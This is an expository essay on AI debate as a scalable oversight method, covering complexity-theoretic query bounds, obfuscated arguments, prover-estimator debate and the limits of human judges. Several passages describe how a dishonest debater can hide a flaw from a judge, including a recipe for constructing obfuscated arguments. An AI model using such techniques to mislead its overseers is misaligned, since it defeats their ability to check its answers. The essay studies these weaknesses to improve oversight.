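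The same count gives a lower bound. If f depends on every bit of the question, the verifier must be able to reach all n of them. Otherwise, flipping a bit it cannot reach would sometimes change the right answer without changing the verdict. So ℓ must be at least log n. For example, deciding whether a million bits contain an odd number of ones takes at least 20 queries. Randomness hardly helps, because a verifier that errs at most a third of the time still needs at least log n − 3 queries, which is 17 in this example.

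Nobody is likely to prove a much higher lower bound for a specific problem soon. If someone proved that a problem in NP needed log n + 6 queries, they would also have proved that its circuits need at least 8n gates. Researchers have worked on circuits for decades, and the best such bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite is about 5n.

### A constant and a logarithm

A constant number of bits is enough in one theorem, while the other requires a logarithmic number even from a verifier that tosses coins, because the two theorems count different things. Condon and colleagues count only the bits that the verifier reads from the transcript. To decide whether a million bits contain an odd number of ones, their verifier could read all of them, ignore the debate, and have a count of zero. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also count every bit of the question that the verifier reads.

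The accounts also differ in how the verifier learns where to look. In the single-step challenge with a million gates, Bob uses 20 of the 23 bits to identify the gate. In the randomised debates, coin tosses determine where the verifier looks, and they don't count as reading.

Whether a count of a human judge's reading should include the question depends on how long the question is. A one-line question takes almost no time to read. But *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of training a language model to write legal contracts, where having a person read a long contract in full would be too expensive for a single training label. The contract is part of the question in this example, so a count that excludes the question would miss most of the judge's work.

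### A bit is not a minute

Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that their theorem supports debate as a practical method. The human time needed would grow with log n instead of with the difficulty of the computation, and each check could be extremely simple. They say a verifier needs only around 20 queries for a question of a million bits.

That figure is the lower bound. The number of queries that their method guarantees will suffice depends on the size of the ordinary verifier's circuit. For a question of n = one million bits, the method takes 43 queries if the circuit has n² gates and 103 if it has n^5. Both numbers are small, so the more serious doubt is whether a person can make each query quickly.

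When Bob names a faulty gate in a circuit, a judge can read "gate 734,512" at a glance and then only has to see that 1 AND 0 is not 1. In an argument that needs a human judge, however, the step Bob names will be an inference in words or in ordinary mathematics, which can take much longer to check. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had annotators, most with advanced training in mathematics, label every step of 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems. Labelling the 1,860 steps took over 500 hours, including three rounds of review, or about 16 minutes for each one-bit label of "correct" or "incorrect".

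Checking a whole solution took about two and a half hours on average, so a challenge that left a single step to check might cut the work to a ninth. But this assumes that someone can judge the step without reading the others. The annotators had to follow the whole solution because, under the rules, a step was incorrect if it relied on an earlier mistake. A judge who went straight to step seven would still have to find out what the symbols mean and what the earlier steps established.

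A gate needs no such context, since it has two inputs and the verifier can locate both. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, try to make the steps of ordinary proofs checkable without such context too. A language model rewrites the proof as a series of modules, each stating its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them. The model then checks each module separately, taking the results cited in that module as given.

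One of their examples shows why a verifier needs to see the premises. A lemma in a proof about a set S cites an earlier result that S cannot contain both a number d and its negative, but uses it as though all the nonzero members of S had the same sign. A set containing 3 and −5 can satisfy the earlier result and still have members of both signs. A reader can spot the error by comparing the two statements, but not from the later lemma alone.

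Barkallah and colleagues prove that the amount of text needed for each check does not grow with the length of the proof, provided the modules are short, cite few others and inherit assumptions through only a few levels. In their tests, the modules stayed the same size as the proofs got longer. The rewriting can introduce errors, so they add an optional step that compares the new version with the original. In a debate, Alice could write in modules from the start, and Bob could object to any module that misquoted another. This should work best in mathematics, where authors can state all their premises. It is harder to list everything that a forecast or a reading of a historical document relies on.

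### The opponent reads the rest

The verifier can skip a million gates only because Bob checks them. Some computer systems already divide the work this way. *Verde*, by Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), is a system for clients who rent computers to train or run neural networks and don't trust the owners. The client gives the same job to two providers. If their results differ, a referee program finds the first training step on which they disagree, then the first operation within that step, and recomputes only that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model. The client gets the right result if at least one provider is honest. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) describes a similar search, in which machine judges check only the first disputed step.

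The referee does less work, but the total work at least doubles because both providers run the whole job. Arun and colleagues put the total at less than ten times the work of the job alone, compared with at least 10,000 times for cryptographic proofs that need no second provider. Honest providers must also get results that agree to the last bit. Ordinary hardware doesn't ensure this, because the rounding in a sum of three numbers depends on which two the machine adds first. Arun and colleagues had to write a library that fixes the order, which added about 60% to the work of running and training a small Llama model. Human judgements can't be made to agree this way. Two honest readers may disagree about whether a study supports a claim, so a disagreement between them doesn't prove that one side is wrong about the facts or lying.

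Bob can read less if Alice's argument would still hold with a few of its parts wrong. In an example from Li and colleagues, a claim is true if most of the published papers on a topic are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob checks ten of the 66 at random, he will find a false one 96% of the time. If Alice says instead that 50 support it, a single false one may overturn the majority, and ten random checks would find it only 20% of the time. Bob would have to check all 50. Under Li and colleagues' rules, Alice loses if her argument depends this heavily on every part.

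The theorem on O(log n) queries assumes debaters of unlimited power, so Bob never overlooks the wrong step, but real models do. In 2025, Pandit and colleagues asked 29 models to name the first wrong step in a solution or say that there was none. GPT-5 did best, with an accuracy of about 71%, averaged over flawed and flawless solutions. By May 2026, GPT-5.4 mini caught around 90% of the wrong steps in the same solutions when Barkallah and colleagues pooled eight runs, although pooling also adds false alarms. Chen and colleagues doubt more generally that we can count on having two equally able debaters, one of them truthful. If Bob is weaker than Alice, or has no reason to expose her, the verifier's 23 queries offer no protection.

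Brown-Cohen and colleagues list several of these gaps as open problems. They ask whether debates between actual language models need as few queries as the theory predicts, and whether the number of queries stays logarithmic when the debaters have limited computing power. They also ask whether adding a third debater would reduce that number.

They also ask about verifiers whose workings nobody can write down, such as a large language model. For debate to decide every problem in PSPACE with O(log n) queries, Alice has to write out each step of the verifier's computation, which she can't do for a language model or a person. If the ordinary debate depends on human judgements, she can at most predict them, and checking a prediction means asking the judge. Another of their questions is how many times a debate would need to ask the judge, on top of its queries.

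## What it costs when each step needs a human judgement

Brown-Cohen and colleagues count each bit a verifier reads as a query. Asking a person whether a study is sound takes far longer than reading a bit, so theorists count such questions separately. They treat the person as an oracle, a black box whose answers the verifier can use without seeing where they come from. Each question the verifier asks the oracle is a human-judgement query.

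*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* gives the example of a research review on whether caffeine helps college students learn. A researcher tells an AI system to collect the studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and combine the results. A program can do the statistics, but a person has to judge whether a flaw is "clear". At ten minutes per study, judging 400 studies would take about 67 hours.

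In this model the debaters can also consult the box, without using any human time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post that explains the paper, describes the debaters' queries as predictions of what a person would say. Only the verifier's queries go to an actual person, and only during training. Once the system is in use, people trust its answer unless the opposing debater points out a flaw.

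### Why one prover is no longer enough

Shamir's theorem, that a single prover can convince a verifier of any true claim in PSPACE, fails for some black boxes. Suppose a box accepts 100-bit questions, and a prover correctly claims that it answers "no" to all 2^100 of them. The prover convinces a verifier that puts a million questions to the box. If we then change the box's answer to the question the verifier is least likely to ask, the claim becomes false. But the verifier has less than one chance in 10^24 of asking that question, so the same messages from the prover still convince it. A second debater, Bob, solves the problem by naming the question for the verifier to ask.

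*The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* (Fortnow, 1994) describes how such boxes misled researchers. In 1986 Fortnow and Sipser constructed a box for which some claims of this "no exceptions" kind have no interactive proof. They conjectured that the same was true without a box. Three years later Fortnow and three colleagues proved the opposite, using a method that does not work with boxes.

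Fortnow attributes the difference to algebra. The method replaces logic with arithmetic, for example by turning "x AND y" into the product xy, which gives the right value whenever x and y are 0 or 1. The verifier can then ask for the value at x = 3 and y = 5, where a false claim is much easier to expose than at 0 or 1. But a person who can judge whether a study is flawed can't say what the answer would be if one of the bits were 5.

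The PCP theorem, which lets a verifier check a suitably written proof by reading a constant number of bits, also fails. Fortnow constructs a box for which, given any fixed power of the question's size, some problem in NP requires the verifier to read more bits than that. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) prove in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that no short argument can establish the result of a computation that queries a random box, even if the argument is interactive and only has to be secure against provers with limited computing power.

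Single-prover proofs keep improving for computations that involve no human judgement. *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) covers computations of up to n^O(log n) steps in polynomial memory, with a polynomial-time verifier and a prover whose work is polynomial in the length of the computation. These improvements don't carry over to computations that include human judgements. The PSPACE theorem for debates does carry over, because the debaters narrow their dispute to a single step, and if that step needs a human judgement, the verifier can ask for it.

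### One human answer per debate

The PSPACE theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Doubly-efficient debate, introduced in 2023, drops that assumption for the honest debater. It uses the single-step challenge, and Alice's written steps include her prediction of each human answer. If Bob disputes a prediction, the verifier asks a person the question, and the answer decides the debate.

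The verifier makes at most one human-judgement query, however long the computation is. This cuts the 67 hours of human judgement in the caffeine review to ten minutes. For a computation of T steps, the honest debater's work grows only as T log T, and the honest debater can win even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

The method covers any problem whose solution a person could check step by step, given enough time. Alice can also come up with the solution herself. For example, if the researcher asks only whether caffeine improves learning, Alice would write a plan, justify it and carry it out, while Bob looks for a mistake in any of the three. In complexity theory, these problems form the class NP with the black box added.

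People often disagree about whether a flaw is clear, so the paper also gives a version in which the box answers at random, with a fixed probability of "yes" for each question. Alice might predict that three quarters of people would call a study flawed. If Bob objects, the verifier asks a number of raters and compares her figure with the share who call the study flawed.

The number of raters depends on a quantity K. If no answer's probability changes by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final result changes by at most K points. The number of human-judgement queries grows as K², so it does not depend on the length of the computation if K doesn't.

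That constant can be enormous. The paper's protocol takes 192 × (150K)² × log 100 samples, which is about 20 million answers for K = 1. A more careful proof could probably reduce that number greatly. But the verifier would still have to estimate a proportion from a sample, and getting within three percentage points takes about a thousand answers, as in an opinion poll. At ten minutes each, that is about 21 working days.

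A more basic limit, acknowledged in the paper, is that Alice has to write out an argument in which a person could check every step. According to the explanatory post, this argument may be much longer than the reasoning the AI system used. A model might reach its answer in a thousand steps, using shortcuts it learned from its training data. If justifying each step takes a thousand human-checkable steps, Alice has to write a million.

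### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Alice could avoid writing most of the million steps by leaving each shortcut unexplained until Bob challenges it. She writes her thousand steps, Bob picks one, and she expands only that step into its thousand parts. That makes 2,000 steps instead of a million, and the difference grows with more levels, but Bob has to know which step to pick.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) report running debates on physics questions with people as debaters and judges. The dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could say where. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

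Their simplest illustration comes from cryptography. A number is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but no known fast method finds its factors on an ordinary computer. Alice nevertheless claims that the number is prime. She divides all the possible factors up to its square root into 1,000 ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these statements is false. Bob knows this, but he would have to factor the number to tell which one. If he guesses, he is right one time in 1,000, and if Alice then divides the chosen range into 1,000 more, he has to guess again. After three rounds, his chance of having guessed right every time is one in a billion.

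Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work in practice, because Bob could explain to the judge that testing for primes is easy and finding factors is hard. The physics arguments had no similar flaw that an opponent could point out. In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, a dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, then repeats the step for the subclaim. After enough rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has made so many false assumptions that almost anything follows from them.

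Barnes and Christiano published two honest argument trees that already had 20 to 30 claims each, although one was less than half written out and the other had only one finished branch. To decide for the honest side at the ends of the branches, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure, which they think is probably an unreasonable requirement.

The judge in such a debate sees a long argument that one debater says is unlikely to contain a flaw and the other says must contain one somewhere. The judge can rarely tell whether the argument is honest or obfuscated by checking a few steps, because almost every step of an obfuscated argument is correct too. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if random checking would find its flaws, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to make it fail. They also think that many important decisions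 rest on long arguments that a few flaws could invalidate.

The explanatory post suggests one solution, in which Bob tests whether Alice can answer the kind of question she claims to answer. He multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice which range contains a factor. He knows the answer, so he can catch her if she bluffs. This works only if Bob can make up questions that look like the real ones and whose answers he knows. For some puzzles built on hash functions, making up a question with a known solution is as hard as solving one.

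### Probabilities in place of objections

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) give Bob an easier job in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, first posted in 2025. Alice still splits her claim into subclaims, but Bob only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. In every round but the last, the verifier checks whether Bob's new estimates fit his previous one. In the last round, it compares his estimate with a human judgement. Alice scores in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she was right about its direction.

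In the factoring example, Bob gives each of the 1,000 ranges a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will almost certainly pick a range without one. Bob's estimate for that range is off by only 0.1 percentage points, so Alice gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw she can't find herself.

A dishonest Bob can exploit the same rule. Suppose the number is prime and all 1,000 statements are true. Bob says that one is false but he can't tell which, so each has a 99.9% chance of being true. He has rejected Alice's whole claim, but she can't point to an error larger than 0.1 percentage points. The method therefore guarantees a win for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when no subclaim's chance of being wrong exceeds some small amount, the chance of a wrong conclusion is at most a modest multiple of that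 amount. The multiple is 1,000 in the prime example, but only 4 for the claim that a majority of studies support a drug, if two thirds of them do.

An unstable argument can't help a dishonest Alice, because Bob can still beat her on average. The method therefore errs by rejecting some true claims. But winning only on average is a weakness, since it allows wrong answers to a small fraction of questions. Bob also needs more computing power than Alice, by a factor that includes 2^(3q) when she makes q subclaims in a round. The theorem assumes that q is a small constant. For q = 99, 2^(3q) is about 10^89.

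### Ninety-nine papers

The protocol Li and colleagues published in 2026 removes both weaknesses. Its guarantee holds for each question, and Bob can follow a fixed recipe whatever Alice does. The recipe builds on their example of the 99 papers, where a claim is true only if most of the papers are correct and support it.

One random check exposes a false claim about one time in four if Alice says that 66 papers support it, but perhaps only one time in 50 if she says that 50 do. Bob needs a measure of this difference that also works for rules other than a majority vote.

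The measure is called fractional block sensitivity, or r. Imagine that Alice has to misreport enough answers to change the outcome and chooses them at random, so as to make each single answer as unlikely as possible to be among them. Bob then checks one answer. If both choose as well as they can, r is 1 divided by Bob's chance of hitting a misreported answer. (A "block" is a set of answers that would change the outcome if all of them changed, and "fractional" refers to Alice's freedom to spread her probability over several blocks.)

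| Alice's claim about the 99 papers | Fewest misreports if the conclusion is false | Chance that one check finds a misreport | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 support it, and a majority is enough | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 75 support it, and a majority is enough | 26 | 35% | 2.9 |
| 66 support it, and a majority is enough | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 55 support it, and a majority is enough | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 support it, and a majority is enough | 1 | 2% | 50 |
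| All 99 support it, and all must | 1 | 1% | 99 |

Before the debate, everyone agrees on a limit for r and on a rule for combining answers, such as a majority vote. Alice states her claim, divides it into subclaims and answers each one. If combining her answers under the rule doesn't give her claim, she loses immediately. Bob then calculates r for her answers, and she also loses if it is over the limit. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using weights from the calculation of r, and Alice has to divide that one in turn. After d levels, a person answers the last question, and Alice wins if her answer matches theirs.

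Bob needs to know only how the argument fits together, not which subclaim is false. If Alice's current claim is false, he picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/r. If her top claim is false, the last question after d levels is therefore about a false claim with probability at least 1/r^d. Repeating the debate compensates for this low probability.

Suppose the verdict on each of the 99 papers depends on 99 smaller questions, and each of those on 99 more. Answering all the questions at the lowest level would take 99³ = 970,299 judgements. If r is at most 4 throughout, one run of the debate has at least a 1/4³ = 1/64 chance of exposing a false claim. The next table shows how many runs give a 95% chance of exposing it, and how much of the judge's time they take at ten minutes per run.

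| Levels | Questions at the bottom | Chance per run | Runs for 95% | Judge's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1 in 4 | 11 | just under 2 hours |
| 2 | 9,801 | 1 in 16 | 47 | about 8 hours |
| 3 | 970,299 | 1 in 64 | 191 | 4 working days |
| 5 | 9,509,900,499 | 1 in 1,024 | 3,067 | 64 working days |

A judge with a single day can therefore handle two levels. At three levels, even a single claim takes four days, though answering every question would take about 80 years of working days.

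Li and colleagues prove that no other method can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. At every level, Alice can choose her misreports at random so that any given answer is false with probability at most 1/r. If she repeats this inside each false subclaim, any given question at the bottom has a false answer with probability at most 1/r^d. Asking m of these questions therefore finds a false answer with probability at most m/r^d. In the three-level example, with r equal to 4 throughout, being right 95% of the time requires at least 58 questions. The proof assumes that all the questions at the bottom are different and that the answer to one gives no information about the others.

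### Whose questions count

The lower bound treats Bob and the judge as a single checker and counts all the questions they ask. It therefore doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, where the judge answers only one question and Bob finds the wrong step by going through predictions of all the human answers. Li and colleagues note that the debaters' work then grows with the full number of questions, and they consider this infeasible in most cases.

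In their own protocol, each run ends with one question to the human judge, so the 191 runs need 191 answers. Another of their theorems gives the number of predictions Alice has to make, which in a three-level debate is 3 × 99 = 297 per run, one for each subclaim. The theorem assumes that she can work out the right answer to every subclaim, even near the top of the debate, where a subclaim summarises thousands of smaller questions.

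| Method, with three levels of 99 questions | Answers from the judge | Predictions by the debaters |
|---|---|---|
| The judge answers everything | 970,299 | None |
| Doubly-efficient debate | 1 | About 970,299 |
| Protocol of Li and colleagues, for a 95% chance | 191 | At least 297 by Alice in each run |

In principle, Bob could do most of the judge's work. He could play out the 191 runs against a copy of Alice, compare her last answers with his own predictions, and call the judge only if one looks wrong, so the judge would answer a single question. This would be consistent with the lower bound, since Bob would be asking the other questions, but it would work only as well as Bob predicts human judgements.

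Chen and colleagues' systems have no Bob, so the verifier makes all the checks itself. They assume that the result of a computation stays the same if a small fraction ε of its human answers change. A single prover commits to all the answers in advance, and the verifier asks a person roughly 1/ε questions, chosen at random. When ε is 1%, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding a false answer if more than 1% are false, whether the computation involves ten thousand judgements or ten million. But the full set of instructions has to be fixed at the start, whereas Alice can divide her claims during the debate.

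Li and colleagues also show that one human-judgement query would be enough if the answers followed a low-degree polynomial. A database can be rewritten in that form, but nobody knows how to do this for human judgement. They think further progress requires some assumption of this sort, because their lower bound rules out anything better for a plain black box.

### Claims that hinge on every part

The lower bound is highest when a claim fails if any one of its parts fails. Then r equals the number of parts, and r^d is the number of questions at the bottom, so random checking saves nothing. The halving game for counting primes is an example, with r = 2 in every round, which is why it works only when Bob can tell which half is wrong.

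Many claims about safety have the same form. The explanatory post cites Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who drafted laws containing a few key phrases that gave him enormous power. The legislators who passed the laws didn't notice. The claim that a bill of 2,000 clauses contains no such phrase depends on every clause, so r is 2,000. For the opposite claim, r is 1, because Alice only has to name the harmful clause. If Bob is as shrewd a lawyer as Moses, he finds the phrase and one human judgement settles the matter. If he only suspects that there is one, he is in the same position as with the hidden factor.

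Li and colleagues reply that if a conclusion depends on thousands of imprecise human judgements and one error would overturn it, nobody should have much confidence in it, with or without a debate. Chen and colleagues make a similar point and suggest redundancy, such as asking several people each question and taking the majority answer.

This reply is convincing when people can choose what kind of evidence to rely on. A claim about a drug can rest on a broad majority of studies instead of a narrow one, and Alice needs only one stable argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a programmer who supplies so many overlapping tests that the code is probably right even if some prove little.

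The bill is different, because one bad clause makes it a bad bill, however Alice argues. Having five people judge each clause doesn't change that. Alice then has to misreport three of their answers about one clause, which is 3 out of 10,000 answers. The extra raters protect the result against an occasional slip by one of them, but in the worst case they make a deliberate lie harder to find, and r rises from 2,000 to about 3,300.

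Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that all the relevant problems fall into two groups. Arguments that depend on every detail, such as mathematical proofs, could go to Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, while debates would handle claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Searching a long bill for one harmful clause fits neither group, because every clause matters and no program can check what a phrase will mean in court. In such cases, the judge depends on a debater who can find the flaw.

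## How memory and small errors limit the checking of long arguments

A judge with enough time to read a whole debate may still have forgotten its opening by the end. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can understand only three consecutive statements at a time. In theory, such debates remain powerful. For example, an amateur can judge a game of Go by checking that each move follows the rules and then looking at the final score. More generally, the PSPACE theorem still holds for this judge if the statements have polynomial size. But Irving and colleagues think that judging a few statements at a time feels less natural and that people may do it less accurately.

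The size of the statements matters because a long statement can repeat what came before it, as the moves do in Condon and colleagues' debates. Suppose each statement repeats all the earlier concessions and adds a new one of twenty words. The judge then only has to compare each list with the one before, and both are in the window. If Alice drops a concession, Bob has to object at once, while the judge can still see the list that included it. A hundred concessions come to only 2,000 words, but the repetition raises the total to 101,000, which takes about seven hours to read at 238 words a minute.

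### Verifiers with almost no memory

If the statements have to stay short, the verifier needs some memory of its own. Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz (2014) work out how much in *The Complexity of Debate Checking*. Their verifier reads the debate only once, symbol by symbol, but can reread the question. They start with constant memory, a fixed number of bits however long the question is.

If such a verifier tosses no coins and both debaters see every message, debates decide only the regular languages. A language here is the set of strings of symbols for which the answer is "yes". It is regular if a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise its strings in one pass. For example, a machine with two states can tell whether a string contains an even number of brackets, but no fixed number of states is enough to check that every opening bracket has a matching closing one, because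 the machine has to keep track of how many are still open.

The debaters therefore add nothing, since a machine with constant memory can recognise the regular languages without them. The reason is easiest to see if the verifier has, say, ten states and also reads the question only once, from left to right. For each point in the question, a table can show which debater would win from each state with perfect play. Only 2^10 = 1,024 such tables are possible, and each can be worked out from the table for the next point and the symbol in between. A machine can therefore go through the question backwards, remembering one table at a time, and find the winner without a debate.

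Human memory is also limited, but this theorem is about questions that grow without limit. Twenty bits are enough to count a million open brackets, so a person with a pencil and a fixed amount of paper can handle some very long questions.

Secrecy can make up for missing memory. If Bob, who argues for "no", can hide some of his messages from Alice, constant memory is enough for every problem that an algorithm can solve in 2^O(n) steps, where n is the size of the question. Demirci and colleagues use secrecy in a related construction where the verifier also tosses coins. Alice writes out a long calculation as a series of snapshots of a computer's memory. Bob secretly marks a place in one snapshot where the next will contain an error. The verifier remembers three symbols from that place and compares them with three symbols in the next snapshot. If Alice could see the mark, she would write that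 step correctly and cheat elsewhere. (Bob doesn't have to foresee the future, because the definition only requires that some well-placed mark would expose her.)

Logarithmic memory grows with the logarithm of the question's size, so it can hold a few page numbers or running totals. A verifier with this much memory and no coin tosses can use fully visible debates to decide exactly the problems in P, those that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. If coin tosses or hidden messages are allowed, the verifier can again decide every problem in PSPACE.

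| Verifier's memory | All messages visible, no coin tosses | All messages visible, coin tosses | Some messages hidden, no coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Regular languages | P, with a constant number of tosses | Problems solvable in 2^O(n) steps |
| Logarithmic, with polynomial time | P | PSPACE | PSPACE |

One way to use the coins resembles the three-statement window. Bob writes out the snapshots, and the verifier picks a random position. It compares only the three symbols starting there in each snapshot with the three at the same position in the next. If a calculation has 1,000 snapshots of 1,000 symbols each, the window has about one chance in 1,000 of catching a single false step. To miss a lie less than 1% of the time, the verifier has the debaters go through the calculation 5,000 times, producing five billion symbols. At six characters a word, a person reading day and night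 would need more than six years to read them.

A second method needs far fewer resources. To settle whether a long formula is true, the debaters give a value to each variable everywhere it appears, and they write all these values down twice. The first list groups them by variable, so contradictions appear side by side. The second follows the order of the formula, so the verifier can evaluate the formula as it reads. To check that both lists contain the same entries, the verifier picks a random number and a random prime. For each list, it adds the random number to every entry, multiplies the results, and keeps only the remainder on division by the prime. With 2 as the random number and 11 as the prime, the lists 3, 5, 8 and 8, 3, 5 both leave 9, while 8, 3, 6 leaves 4. Real checks use much larger primes, so that two different lists rarely leave the same remainder.

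A human judge could use part of this idea by asking the debaters to list their facts twice, once by topic and once in the order of the argument. A program could compare the two lists.

### Seeing an argument whole

Philosophers have long worried about relying on memory in an argument. In *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, Descartes distinguishes what we can see at once from what we know by deduction. By deduction we can know that the last link of a long chain is connected to the first without seeing all the links at once, but we have to rely on memory. His remedy is to go through the chain repeatedly, without interruption, until we pass from the first link to the last so quickly that we hardly need memory.

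This may work for ten links. At a minute per link, a single run through a hundred takes an hour and forty minutes, and the judge has probably forgotten the first links by the end. Descartes also recommends writing things down in short symbols and leaving nothing to memory, which is more practical for a judge. Notes preserve the steps, but they don't let the judge grasp the whole argument at once.

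In 1976, Appel and Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They acknowledge that the computations make the proof longer than mathematicians had traditionally considered acceptable. The proof led to a dispute over whether a person must be able to check a proof. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a traditional proof must be surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it and check it. In his view, the new proof had a gap, which Appel and Haken had filled with the results of a well-designed experiment.

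Paul Teller, another philosopher, replied that surveyability is a matter of degree and depends on the reader. A proof that a student cannot survey is still a proof, so one that a professor cannot survey may be too. Secco and Pereira (2017) use Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments to argue that some of the alleged problems disappear. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) describes how a proof can also leave people dissatisfied if it is too convoluted or gives no insight into why the result is true. A proof-checking program has since verified a version of the theorem, which eases the doubt about errors but not this dissatisfaction.

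A debate judge can end up in the position that troubled Tymoczko. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is a lemma on page 1729. Bob answers that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem, and they continue until they have narrowed the dispute to a single inference. The judge may be able to check its logic without knowing what all the terms mean. If the inference is sound, Alice loses, and she can't move on to another step because she said the lemma was the first mistake.

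Irving and colleagues expect readers to be uneasy that the judge has checked only one inference out of thousands of pages. Trust in the rest depends on experimental evidence about the debaters, such as how often they find planted mistakes.

### Hume's doubts about doubts

In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argued that even a proof done by hand rests on experience. The rules of mathematics are certain, but people make mistakes in applying them, so our confidence in a proof should depend on how often we have been right before and on how complicated the question is.

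He then argues that this applies even to the simplest steps. Everyone agrees that a long sum is only probably right. If we shorten it one number at a time until two numbers are left, we never reach a point where probability turns into certainty. And if each addition were certain, the total would be certain too.

Hume next argues that our estimate of our own reliability is also a judgement that may be wrong, so we must rationally allow for error in it. That allowance is another fallible judgement, which needs its own allowance, and so on. He claims that every new doubt weakens the original belief, even when a review of our reliability supports it. He concludes that nothing of the belief remains, since no finite amount can survive endless reductions.

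Hume doesn't think anyone loses all belief this way. After the first or second review, he writes, "the attention is on the stretch", the ideas become faint, and further doubts lose their force. He concludes that belief depends more on feeling and custom than on reasoning.

Most of the objections have been to the premise about reviews. In *Reasoning*, part of a 1785 book, Reid argues that a favourable review should strengthen a belief, just as we trust testimony more after looking into the witness's character and finding nothing wrong. Hume himself had observed that a mathematician grows more confident each time he goes over a proof, and more confident still when his friends approve it. Reid also points out that infinitely many doubts can have a finite total if they shrink. Doubts of 1%, half a per cent, a quarter of a per cent and so on add up to only 2%.

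Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2020), in *The worst ever conceived by a man of genius*, locate the mistake in the mathematics. Let A be the claim that a calculation is right, B a favourable judgement about A, C a favourable judgement about B, and so on. Suppose that A has a 90% chance of being true if B is true and 50% if B is false, and that the same holds at every level. If B is certain, A is 90% likely. If B is only 90% likely, the probability of A falls to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86%. Another level of doubt lowers it to 84.4%, but however many levels we add, it never falls below five sixths, or about 83%. The mistake is to multiply 0.9 by itself at each level, which brings the probability towards zero because it leaves out the cases where B is false but A is true.

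Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, accepts that we are fallible even in mathematics but denies that we have to keep reviewing our reviews. He imagines someone who solves quadratic equations correctly 95% of the time and would lose $1,000 by making a mistake. Insurance against that mistake is worth $50, so this person has a reason to estimate their own reliability. Estimating the accuracy of those estimates would help only if they also had records of how accurate their past estimates were, which hardly anyone has, and there is no evidence to base higher-level estimates on.

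Millican also points out that a bet that pays only if every horse wins becomes less likely to pay with each race added. An extra witness to the same event, however, usually makes it more likely that the event happened, even if that witness is right only 51% of the time. The steps of a proof are like the races, because one false step ruins the proof, as Reid agrees. Reviews are more like the witnesses. Hume was therefore right that confidence should fall as an argument gets longer, but wrong that it should fall with every review.

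### A hundred steps at one slip in a hundred

Suppose a judge misjudges 1% of steps, either passing a bad step or faulting a good one. The chance of judging 100 steps without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If tiredness raises the error rate evenly from 1% at the first step to 3% at the last, the chance falls to about 13%. These rates are only illustrative. To have a 95% chance of judging all 100 steps correctly, the judge could make only about one error in 2,000 steps.

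A slip doesn't always lead to the wrong verdict. Suppose the judge misjudges each step 1% of the time and rejects an argument if any step looks wrong. The judge then accepts a sound argument of 100 steps only 37% of the time. If one of the 100 steps is bad, the judge accepts the argument about 0.4% of the time, since this requires passing the bad step and faulting none of the other 99. Under this rule, slips mostly hurt the honest side. A judge who learned to let doubtful steps through would accept more sound arguments, but also more bad ones.

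A halving debate needs far fewer checks. Seven halvings are enough to find one step among 100, because 2^7 is 128. At the 1% slip rate assumed in the table, a judge has a 93% chance of making all seven checks without a slip. If the judge is tired throughout and slips 3% of the time, the chance is still 81%.

| Steps in the argument | Chance of no slip, checking every step | Halvings needed | Chance of no slip, checking only the halvings |
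|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 7 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 10 | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | Less than 1 in 10^4,000 | 20 | 82% |

The comparison makes the halving debate look somewhat better than it is. Checking whether two halves fit together may be harder than checking one small step, so the slip rate may be higher. The result also depends on Bob. If he picks the right half 95% of the time, he gets all seven choices right only 70% of the time.

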